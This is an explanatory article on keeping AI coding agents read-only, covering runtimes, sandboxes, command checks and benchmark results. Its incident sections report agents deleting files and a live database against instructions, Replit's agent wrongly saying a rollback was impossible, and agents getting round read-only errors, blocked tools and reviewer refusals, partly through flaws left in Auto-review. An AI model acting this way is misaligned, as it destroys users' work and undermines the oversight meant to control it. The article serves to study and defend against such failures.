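# Enforcing read-only instructions in AI coding agents

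## What read-only means for a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on software. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands such as tests and builds, and reports back in ordinary language. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor are among the best known. Many people run these agents on their own computers, in the folder that holds their work, and quite often ask them only to explain a bug or review a change, without editing the files. Whether the files stay unchanged depends partly on the model and partly on the software around it, and "read-only" can refer to an instruction given to the model or a restriction enforced by the software.

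### How an agent reaches the disk

The model cannot read or change files directly. It takes in text and produces text, including tool calls, which are short structured requests that name a tool and its arguments. For example, a tool call might name the shell (the program that runs typed commands) and give the command `cat README.md`. The runtime, a separate program on the user's machine that many engineers call the harness, then carries out or rejects the request.

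*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The runtime assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. The runtime executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls. OpenAI's *Local shell* guide describes the same division of labour for developers who build their own runtime. The model only sends commands, and the developer's code executes them, but the developer has to sandbox or filter them first.

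Most runtimes give an agent two ways to access the disk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, distinguishes built-in tools, which read, write or search files through the runtime's own code, from the shell tool, which can start any program on the machine. A runtime can check every use of a built-in tool. For example, the write tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) rejects every attempt to overwrite an existing file that the agent has not first read in full. That check does not cover the shell, where some other program does the writing. Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 of the 290 reports, where, for example, the runtime refused a write or a deletion through a built-in tool and the agent did the same thing with a shell command.

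A shell command from a coding agent runs under the account of the person who started the agent, so it can delete any file that person could delete. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sorts the effects of an agent's tools into reading, writing and executing, and treats execution as the broadest, because an unrestricted command can rewrite a project's history, install packages or read secrets. Marking a file read-only in the file system does not help much, because the file's owner can remove the mark, and so can an agent running under the owner's account. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that did so with one `chmod` command and carried on editing.

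### An instruction and a mode

A read-only instruction is text that the runtime passes to the model, such as "review only, do not edit", either typed into the prompt or written in a project file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A read-only mode is a runtime setting meant to block changes whatever the model produces. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the runtime, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions affect what the model attempts but don't change what the runtime allows.

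The instruction can fail because it is one input among many. *ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes omission, where the model does not attend to a constraint while generating output, from override, where the model puts finishing the task or copying nearby code ahead of the written guidance. The instruction can also disappear from the model's input. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the runtime compacts it, replacing the history with something shorter. According to Bolin, Codex does this automatically past a threshold. If compaction drops "do not edit", improving the model will not restore it.

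In 56 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and in 28 the instruction had fallen out of its context; some reports involved both. In another 21 reports, the model followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a file, web page or issue, a technique called prompt injection. All of these reports are complaints that somebody chose to publish, so they show how instructions fail but are weak evidence of how often.

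A read-only mode can hold where an instruction fails because code checks the model's output after it is produced, and that check does not depend on how the model reads the conversation. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, put a filter with no model in it between several coding agents and a mock web service. One agent sent 11 forbidden requests, and the filter blocked all of them. The requests were network requests, not file writes, but the same principle applies. The check must run before the tool call executes, and *Authority Is Not a String* points out that a hook that only observes tool calls is not enough.

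Some arrangements that look like modes are closer to instructions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions and will block a push to a server if the user has written "don't push". But Anthropic warns that Claude Code does not store such boundaries as rules. The classifier rereads the transcript at each check, so compaction can erase a boundary. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to add a deny rule, a configured pattern that forbids matching calls.

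Tool labels raise a similar problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a tool's supplier mark it `readOnlyHint: true`. This label is only the supplier's claim, and the protocol's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), acknowledges that a server can make the claim and delete files anyway.

The name of a mode does not fully explain what it blocks. One also has to know which routes to the disk it covers and in which sessions. Codex has three sandbox modes (read-only, workspace-write and danger-full-access). A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on a process and its children. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and MCP tools have to supply their own protection. Claude Code's nearest equivalent is plan mode, in which the agent explores and proposes changes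 while edits stay blocked until the user approves a plan. According to Anthropic, this block does not apply in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made the bypass-permissions setting available.

### How commands change files

OpenAI's *Permissions* page defines read access as allowing commands to read files and list directories, but not to create, modify, rename or delete anything there. A command that makes any of these changes, or alters a file's metadata such as its permissions, is a mutating command. This covers more commands than the phrase "do not edit" suggests.

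The obvious way to break a read-only instruction is to edit a file directly, with a built-in tool or a command like `sed -i`, which rewrites a file in place. Deleting or moving a file is nearly as obvious, though `mv` also overwrites any file that already has the new name, and `find`, usually a search command, deletes the files it matches when run with `-delete`.

Redirection is easier to miss. The `>` sign sends a command's output into a file, and the shell empties that file before the command starts. `sort prices.csv` only reads the file, but adding `> prices.csv` leaves it empty. Claude Code therefore checks a redirect's target separately, even when Anthropic counts the command before it as read-only.

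Git, the usual tool for recording a project's history, has harmless commands such as `git log` and `git diff`, and others that discard uncommitted work. Anthropic lists `git reset --hard`, `git restore .`, `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop` among the commands its classifier presumes would discard uncommitted changes. None of them contains the word "delete", and an agent working in a cluttered folder could mistake them for routine cleanup.

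Side effects are the hardest to see in advance. Tests write caches, builds write compiled programs, and installers download packages and run the scripts inside them. Zhong and colleagues give the example of running `cargo build`, the standard build command for the Rust language, in a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script reads the user's private login key and modifies the shell's configuration, but the user sees what looks like a request to approve an ordinary build, because the text of the command is the same as in a safe project.

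A mutating command is destructive if nobody can reverse its effect from what remains on the disk. That depends on the state of the files as much as on the command. Running `rm payment.py` is mutating but not destructive if the file's latest version is in Git's history, since Git can restore it. If the user has edited the file since the last commit, those edits are lost, and if the file was never in Git, the whole file is lost. Creating a cache is mutating but hardly ever destructive. (MCP's `destructiveHint` instead distinguishes destructive changes from ones that only add something.) In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their data, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss, including uncommitted work. But a user who writes "do not edit anything" hasn't exempted changes that Git could undo, so a read-only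 mode has to block all mutating commands, whether or not they are destructive.

### The payment module

Suppose a user opens a coding agent in the folder of an online shop written in Python and types, "Review the payment module and tell me why the test fails. Do not edit anything." The agent would then read the module and its test, run the test, and clear a temporary folder of files left by earlier runs, in case a stale file is causing the failure.

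Reading is allowed, since the agent cannot do the job without it. Clearing the folder is probably forbidden. Somebody who writes "anything" most likely expects to find the same files afterwards, even if deleting a leftover file is not editing in the narrow sense. If a stale file is the cause, the agent would also be deleting the evidence. Products handle such folders differently. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks deletions in `/tmp`, the shared temporary folder, when the command picks its targets by wildcard rather than by name. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page, Codex's workspace-write mode counts `/tmp` as part of the workspace, the area in which the agent may write. In that mode, the sandbox would allow the deletion.

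Whether the agent may run the test is unclear. The user asked why it fails, and running it is the normal way to find out. But pytest, a common test runner for Python, writes to the disk as it works. Its cache plugin records which tests failed and is enabled by default, according to pytest's *How to re-run failed tests and maintain state between test runs*. Python itself may also save compiled copies of the modules it loads. Most users would not mind, except those who have to keep the folder unchanged to the last byte, for example as evidence after a security breach. The test itself is more worrying, because it might add rows to a local database or charge a dummy card through a payment provider's trial server. The agent can check for some of these effects by reading the test before running it.

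The agent can avoid writing pytest's cache by turning off the cache plugin with `-p no:cacheprovider`, or the user can run the test in an environment where writes fail. When pytest can't write the cache, it catches the error and issues a warning, so the test can still give its result. But a test that needs its own temporary file would fail under a strict sandbox for a reason unrelated to the bug, and the agent could easily report the wrong cause.

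### One command through the layers

The example command is `pytest tests/test_payment.py`, in a session where the user has both typed the request above and selected a read-only mode. The layers below are in a typical order, though products differ in the details and some omit a layer.

The command starts as text written by the model, and "Do not edit anything" has its main effect at this stage. The model may add the option that disables the cache, propose reading the test first, or do neither.

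The runtime then looks up the task permission, which defines what this session allows. *Codex Source Dive (IV)* describes a shell call in Codex as a request that the runtime resolves against the current environment and permission profile before anything runs. The user sets the permission with the `/permissions` command. If the user had typed the read-only instruction but left Codex in workspace-write, this layer would have allowed writes to the project.

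The command check then compares the command's text with the runtime's rules. Claude Code tries deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules. It also has a built-in list of commands it treats as read-only, including `cat` and `grep`. A test runner can execute any code in the project, so running one should require a decision.

That decision falls to the approval step, where a policy determines when the runtime must stop and ask the user. Here, the user sees only the command `pytest tests/test_payment.py`, with no mention of a cache or a database.

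If the runtime keeps the approved command inside the sandbox, the operating system starts pytest under the session's limits. Any process that pytest launches inherits them, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* page notes of Git, package managers and test runners generally. The sandbox is the first layer that acts on actual writes rather than a description of them. Pytest reads the module and runs the test, but the operating system blocks its attempt to save its cache. However, many runtimes respond to a failure inside the sandbox by offering to run the command again outside it. If the user approves this request, called an escalation, pytest writes its cache.

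Any file operation that the sandbox doesn't block is treated as an ordinary action by the user's account. The file system's own permissions still apply, but they are meant to keep other people out, so they let the owner of the payment module change or delete it.

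## Reported cases of agents ignoring instructions not to change things

Most public accounts of agents breaking a limit come from users who lost something. The three best-known cases involve Cursor, Replit and a small company called PocketOS. In each, the user thought a limit protected the data, but the agent changed or deleted it anyway. Cursor's Plan Mode was a product setting, while Replit's "code freeze" was only an instruction to the agent. PocketOS also had written rules, but its main weakness was an access token that gave the agent far more access than its task required.

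### Cursor's Plan Mode

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its Plan Mode, like Claude Code's, is meant to prevent changes until the user approves a plan. In December 2025, a user complained on Cursor's forum about a session with the model Claude Opus 4.5, in a thread titled *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*. Most of the details come from an incident report that the user asked the agent to write and then attached to the complaint.

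A user had two remote machines running automated tests and asked a coding agent why a status page wrongly showed two test runs as in progress. The agent mistook some folders for stale leftovers and deleted them with `rm -rf`, first on one machine and then on the other. The folders held about 70 files in the project's Git history. The agent then made new commits to repair the damage, so the repository no longer matched its shared copy. It also started duplicate test processes. The user then wrote, "get everything into the correct state to run and DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged this, then killed running processes and tried to start others. Git restored the files on one machine. On the other, they were still missing when the agent wrote its report, and the user may have lost the results of a test run that the agent had killed.

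So the deletions came before "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". That instruction was also a little awkward, because getting a system into the correct state may well require stopping a process, but starting new processes plainly violated the instruction. It is less clear whether Plan Mode was on during the deletions. The user said only that most of the damage happened in that mode, and the agent's report lists only the later process commands as violations of it. The agent began the session by building a new feature, which Plan Mode should have prevented, so the mode had probably changed at some point.

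A Cursor staff member replied that this was "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". They also asked for request IDs, a screenshot and confirmation that the Plan Mode indicator had been on, but nobody posted these before the thread closed. The reply shows that the staff member found the failure believable, but they had no records to investigate when they called it a bug.

Other threads make the bug more credible. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, the same user had already reported that Cursor left Plan Mode by itself while nobody was at the desk, and that the agent then created about 50 files. According to the agent's report, its input included a message telling it to implement the plan, which the user had never typed. Staff replied that the team knew of the problem and was working on it.

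Three more threads, apparently from the same user, concern a version built on 19 December 2025:

- In *Another PLAN-mode disaster*, the user returned to Plan Mode after a test change crashed the program. Opus 4.5 edited a source file and compiled it anyway.
- In *PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited a deployment script and committed the change. The user had written "just put the sed commands in the deploy-local script", which could pass for permission to start. Staff called this a known issue.
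- In *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, the agent tried to install packages, then to delete lines from a live file with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. The user cancelled the installation, and the `sudo` command failed because it needed a password. Staff conceded that Plan Mode's boundaries did not always apply correctly. The user later reported a week of heavy use without a recurrence.

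While Plan Mode was on, Cursor added a reminder to the model's input that it "MUST NOT make any edits". One staff member said this reminder is usually enough to steer a model back into Plan Mode, but that a model can get the mode wrong, especially in a long conversation. If the runtime had been blocking edits, a model's mistake about the mode would not have mattered. Plan Mode therefore seems to have been closer to a read-only instruction than to an enforced read-only mode, at least in these sessions. The user suspected a different fault because the button had changed from Plan to Agent without being touched, and both faults could have occurred.

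The best evidence is Carlos_Pineiro's report, *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, which describes the same failure with Claude Opus 4.6 in a March 2026 version of Cursor and includes a request ID and a screenshot. Cursor staff confirmed that the issue was known and advised starting a fresh chat, because the agent followed the constraint more reliably early in a session. They later said that an update had fixed it.

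In *Delete file protection doesn't protect agent use system commands to delete files*, a user had turned on Cursor's protection against file deletion, but the agent deleted a folder with a PowerShell command. Zhong and colleagues described this same gap between built-in tools and the shell.

### Replit's code freeze

Replit is a service where people build and host applications by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building there. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, but did not name the model behind the agent.

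The freeze, which Fortune calls a protective measure, was an instruction rather than a setting. SaaStr wrote that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze. The development and live versions of the application also shared one database, although SaaStr had assumed that they were separate. This gave the agent direct access to the live data, so data was lost when it broke the freeze. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke that one too, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

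The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a planning-only mode. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is a stronger safeguard because it protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

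Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, still reach the live one when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

The database was on a server and the agent never touched a file on Lemkin's computer, so a sandbox that protected local files would not have saved the database.

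### PocketOS and the access token

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described how Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used `curl`, a program that sends web requests, to tell Railway to delete a storage volume, which held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on the volume, so the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

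This case is weaker evidence of disobedience than it first appears. Crane presented it as an agent breaking its written safety rules, and the agent agreed when asked. But the rule it quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them, and deleting a cloud volume is not a Git command. Crane also does not describe an order to change nothing, or say that Plan Mode was on. The agent did clearly go beyond its task, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and it apparently had an instruction never to guess.

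It is much clearer how the credentials failed. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. He blamed Railway, saying its tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project or environment, but that the setup process had not made the choice obvious. Railway also carried out deletions immediately when a program requested them, although users who deleted something on its website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay for programs.

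Railway recovered all the data. It had off-site copies, and Abdelwahab explained that the backups Crane thought lost had only looked unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, making contact with Crane. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything, along with an old part of Railway's interface that lacked the delay. Crane's original post overstates the final loss because it was written before the recovery.

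A sandbox that limited only local file writes would not have stopped this deletion, because the agent made it through a web request. Blocking network access would have stopped it, and hiding unrelated files from the agent would have kept it from getting the token. A sandbox limited to local writes would also have failed in the December Plan Mode case, where the agent deleted the files over a remote connection to other machines.

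### Originals deleted by mistake

In a September 2026 case reported in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code to copy some local files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. In the last, the agent cleared out an old test folder containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other places on the disk. These pointed to the developer's live files. The cleanup followed them and deleted around 55,550 files, 48,218 of them live. It also destroyed the stored contents in the project's Git database, so Git could still list the files but not restore them.

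The agent was apparently trying to obey, and broke the instruction because it misjudged what its command would delete. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), also described GPT-5.6's deletions of home directories as honest mistakes. A more obedient model might not have helped, but a sandbox that allowed writes only to the copies could have prevented the deletions if it checked where each junction led. The evidence for the incident is thin, though, because TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traces the story to a Reddit post that is no longer online.

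### Incident reports as evidence

A failure rate can't be calculated from these cases, or from the complaints that Zhong and colleagues studied, because nobody knows how many users gave similar instructions to agents that obeyed. Larger collections have the same problem. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that collected nearly 700 incidents from posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. In these incidents, AI systems acted against their users' intentions or deceived them. People are more likely to post about an agent that wrecked something than about one that obeyed, and the number of posts also grows as more people use agents. Measuring a failure rate requires controlled tests, in which researchers also count the times the model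 obeyed.

Every collection also depends on who compiled it and what they could find. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* covers only cases with lost data, and Adversa AI sells a product meant to prevent such losses. Its list would leave out the `sudo` command that failed because it needed a password, although that case shows Plan Mode's weakness just as well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 24 of these in public documents, and 21 of the 24 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. That probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. METR also warns that there may be far more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

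Details change as people retell a case. Crane describes the December Plan Mode thread as a case where the agent deleted files despite an order to stop, and Adversa AI gives much the same impression, but the deletions came before the order. Lemkin's remark about giving an instruction eleven times in capital letters also appears in different contexts. SaaStr connects it to the code freeze, while in The Register's report it follows a complaint that the agent had filled a database with fictional people.

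An agent's "confession" deserves the least weight. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and PocketOS's agent wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given, which Crane took as the agent speaking "on the record". But a model writes such a message as it writes any other, by generating a plausible reply to the conversation so far, not by using a record of why it chose the earlier command. The blog AI Weirdness shows that ChatGPT will even apologise for things that never happened, such as advising a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive.

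These messages can be wrong about facts as well as reasons, as Lemkin found when the supposedly impossible rollback worked. The reports that Cursor's agent wrote about itself contain both facts and reasons. Cursor could check the list of commands against its logs, but not the claim that "debugging momentum" had led the agent to ignore Plan Mode. The runtime's log of tool calls is much better evidence, and is presumably what Cursor's staff wanted when they asked for request IDs. The agent did not effectively erase the evidence from its transcripts or logs in any of METR's 44 cases.

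## How often models obey when nothing enforces the instruction

To measure obedience, a test has to forbid something and then count how often the model does it anyway. Only some tests of coding agents do this. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* added a written rule against editing read-only files. Dhuri gave agents a page of rules and then put temptations in their way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports what models do just after they meet a refusal. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

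Most of the larger tests measure overreach instead. They give the model an ordinary task without telling it to leave anything alone, and count how often it does more than the user asked. OpenAI's destructive-action scores and the academic benchmarks with thousands of runs both work this way. A model that overreaches without a prohibition may still obey a clear one, so these figures don't show how often models disobey instructions.

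### A written rule about locked files

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* started from 100 real Claude Code sessions. The researchers cut each session partway through, and a second model continued it by playing the user and making up the results of tool calls. The simulated user wanted a feature that required changing one particular file. When the agent tried to write to that file, it got a read-only error.

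Without any rule, the three models in the test tried to get past the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. A model could reasonably mistake the error for a misconfigured permission, which programmers routinely fix. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a project instruction in a CLAUDE.md file not to edit read-only files or change their permissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped trying to get past the protection completely. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of the 100 sessions.

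Kimi's failures varied in seriousness. In one session, it called the rule a hard constraint and then reasoned that it had to work around it. In another, it broke the rule by changing the protected file's permissions, but then reread the rule and put its new code in a different file, leaving the protected file intact.

A short written rule had a very large effect on two of the models, but the exact size is uncertain because 100 runs without a failure don't show that a model never fails. A model that broke the rule 3% of the time would still complete 100 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. The test was also partly artificial, with no real runtime or file system. The same small DeepSeek model simulated the user and judged the results, which might have favoured the larger DeepSeek model. The test didn't include any Claude models.

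In the test, the user asked for a change that the project file forbade, so the model could not follow both. A user who writes "review only" creates no such conflict, which should make an ordinary read-only request easier to follow. But the test was easier in another respect, because the simulated part of each session lasted at most three exchanges. It therefore provides little evidence about long sessions in which compaction removes the instruction.

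The wording of the rule may also matter. In the earlier experiment that inspired this scenario, telling models not to edit read-only files often failed, while telling them to stop and report the problem worked. A plausible reason is that a model told only not to edit is left with a task it can't complete, and reporting the problem gives it a way to finish.

### Rules files

Dhuri tested whether a page of rules makes an agent less likely to do things it shouldn't. Three agents worked in small test projects with their permission prompts turned off. The projects contained temptations, such as a web address that the documentation marked "do not use" and an access token with far broader permissions than the task needed. Only some runs included the rules file.

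The agents attempted forbidden actions in only 5 of the 90 steps that the filter recorded, three times without the rules file and twice with it. OpenCode, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model, made all five attempts. Dhuri said this was too few to tell whether the file helped. It may have, because in all five runs without the file, OpenCode used the access token it had found. It didn't use that token in any of the five runs with the file, although in one of those runs it tried a different token and the filter blocked it.

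The same study shows that following a rule can make an agent's work worse. The project file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add a safeguard against duplicate requests, which the tasks had not asked for. Three agents followed the task. Codex followed the safeguard rule, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Adding more rules to a project file to restrain an agent may therefore have unintended side effects.

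Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied real projects. They turned the explicit instructions in files such as AGENTS.md into scripts that checked the changes agents had committed. These were instructions of every sort, not just prohibitions. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others never. An agent that obeys 80% of instructions might therefore still ignore a particular user's instruction every time.

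### After a refusal

Codex has an optional feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and can refuse them. OpenAI built a test that begins just after such a refusal, with a message telling the agent that its action was judged unsafe and not to try anything substantially similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. Nearly all of these attempts were retries of a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, Sol exploited weaknesses that OpenAI had left in the Auto-review setup. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, made no attempts.

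A companion test replaced the reviewer's message with barriers in the working environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI says that most of these situations were low-stakes and that its usual safeguards were off.

The 5% and 64% figures for the same model come from different tasks, so the comparison is not controlled. The gap is consistent with the locked-file results, where models mostly ignored a bare error but two of the three obeyed a written rule. Models seem much more likely to obey an explicit prohibition than to stop at an obstacle whose meaning they have to infer. A read-only instruction is therefore worth writing down even when a technical limit is also in place, because otherwise the agent may treat the limit as a fault to repair.

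### Overreach on ordinary requests

Many users ask a question without forbidding changes and expect only an answer. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* also tested sessions in which every user message was a "how" or "why" question. GPT-5.6 Terra edited, created or deleted files in 6 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one session, the user asked why Kimi had chosen a silent fallback over an error. Kimi agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files.

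A person who checked a sample of these verdicts disagreed with three out of ten, because in those cases the model had changed only comments or documentation. A read-only instruction would forbid those edits too, so the stricter count is more useful here.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, an open-source agent. In a typical scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. When the request was tersely worded, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

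The researchers noticed that the results depended on whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch. They compared the two versions on 76 scenarios in Claude Code:

| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with scope stated | Overreach without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The researchers picked these scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound on how much clear limits in the prompt help. In the full benchmark, where the amount of clutter and the style of the prompt also varied, overreach by GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points lower when the prompt listed what was out of bounds than when it stated no limits. The difference was not statistically significant. Stating the scope probably helps, but how much depends heavily on the task.

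The choice of agent made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. These rates may be somewhat too high, since human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 25 flagged runs in a sample scored automatically.

Other benchmarks give similar figures. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks, while still appearing to finish the task. *SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but it deliberately spends more runs on the scenarios that most often cause trouble. This helps it find weaknesses but makes its figure unsuitable for estimating how often an ordinary user would encounter overreach.

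### When the request is vague

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when a request is unclear. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. The researchers worded each task in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wording varied in how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and how much harm a mistake would do. The files, tools and correct action for each task stayed the same.

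The agents ran without approval prompts. After each run, a script compared the system's state before and after to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than necessary. Depending on the combination of agent and model, the agent did at least one of these in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where it took action, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract presents the higher range as a share of all runs, but the detailed results show that it leaves out the runs where the agent did nothing.

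How precisely the prompt identified the target mattered most. When the prompt identified it exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs where it acted. When the prompt was vaguest, with phrases like "the old one" that could fit several objects, the figure was 8.6%. The agents tended to pick a plausible candidate and go ahead. The possible harm made hardly any difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would hit a shared or live system.

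Some agents asked for clarification far more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of its runs in OpenCode. The runtime also mattered. A small Codex model asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but in 10.5% inside OpenCode.

UnderSpecBench tested small or older models, so the exact rates are probably out of date. It also contains no prohibitions, but it is relevant here because read-only instructions can be vague too. If told "Don't touch the important files", an agent has to guess which files are important, and agents evidently guess readily and often badly. An instruction such as "Do not change any file in this folder" requires much less guessing.

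### OpenAI's destructive-action scores

OpenAI has published scores for a test of whether its models avoid destroying a user's work during a coding task. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the project contains planted user changes and data that the model could easily overwrite, and the model has to finish its task and leave them alone. A score of 0.90 means that the model avoided destructive actions in 90% of cases. The April scores below come from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and the July scores come from the GPT-5.6 card.

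| Model | Avoided destruction, April | Avoided destruction, July | Also did the task correctly, July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The scores are not fully comparable, so the models' apparent improvement until April and decline afterwards is uncertain. GPT-5.5 scores 0.90 in one card and 0.88 in the other, and OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from recent snapshots of older models and may shift. Neither card gives the number of cases or a margin of error for this test, so a difference of 0.02 may not be meaningful.

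More importantly, OpenAI changed the prompt. It tested and released its earlier models with extra text urging them to be careful about overwriting things. For GPT-5.6 it removed that text and tried to train the same caution into the model, so that the model could work more independently. The drop from 0.88 to 0.83 might therefore reflect a less careful model, the missing text, or both. A user who types a clear warning partly replaces that text, and might get a better result than the card suggests.

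The last column is a useful check on the others because a model can avoid destroying anything by doing nothing. Sol left the user's work alone in 83% of cases, but it both did that and completed the task correctly in only 44%.

A harder test in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 asked models to undo their own changes after a long session in which a simulated user had been working on the same files. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57% of cases and undid its own changes perfectly in 52%. GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work in 53% of cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in 8%, although GPT-5.3-Codex had scored slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the ordinary test. Cleaning up seems especially risky because the agent has to keep track of which changes were its own. Given these scores, asking an agent to put everything back is a poor remedy after it has broken a read-only instruction.

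OpenAI's card for Astra also reports a separate test in simulated office software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI added a written policy telling the model when to stop and ask the user, Sol's rate also fell to 0.0%. This is another sign that written instructions have an effect, at least when they say what the model should do instead. Sol's failure rate on the coding test was 17%, which shows how much the rate depends on the test.

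### Deployment simulation

Artificial tests can't easily show how a model will behave in daily work. OpenAI tries to predict this with deployment simulation, which the GPT-5.6 card describes for coding agents. OpenAI takes real sessions in which its staff used earlier models, cuts each one off at some point, and has both the old and the new model continue from there. Running their commands could alter real systems, so another model simulates the results, using a copy of the project as it was at that point. A monitoring model then reads each model's actions and written reasoning and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

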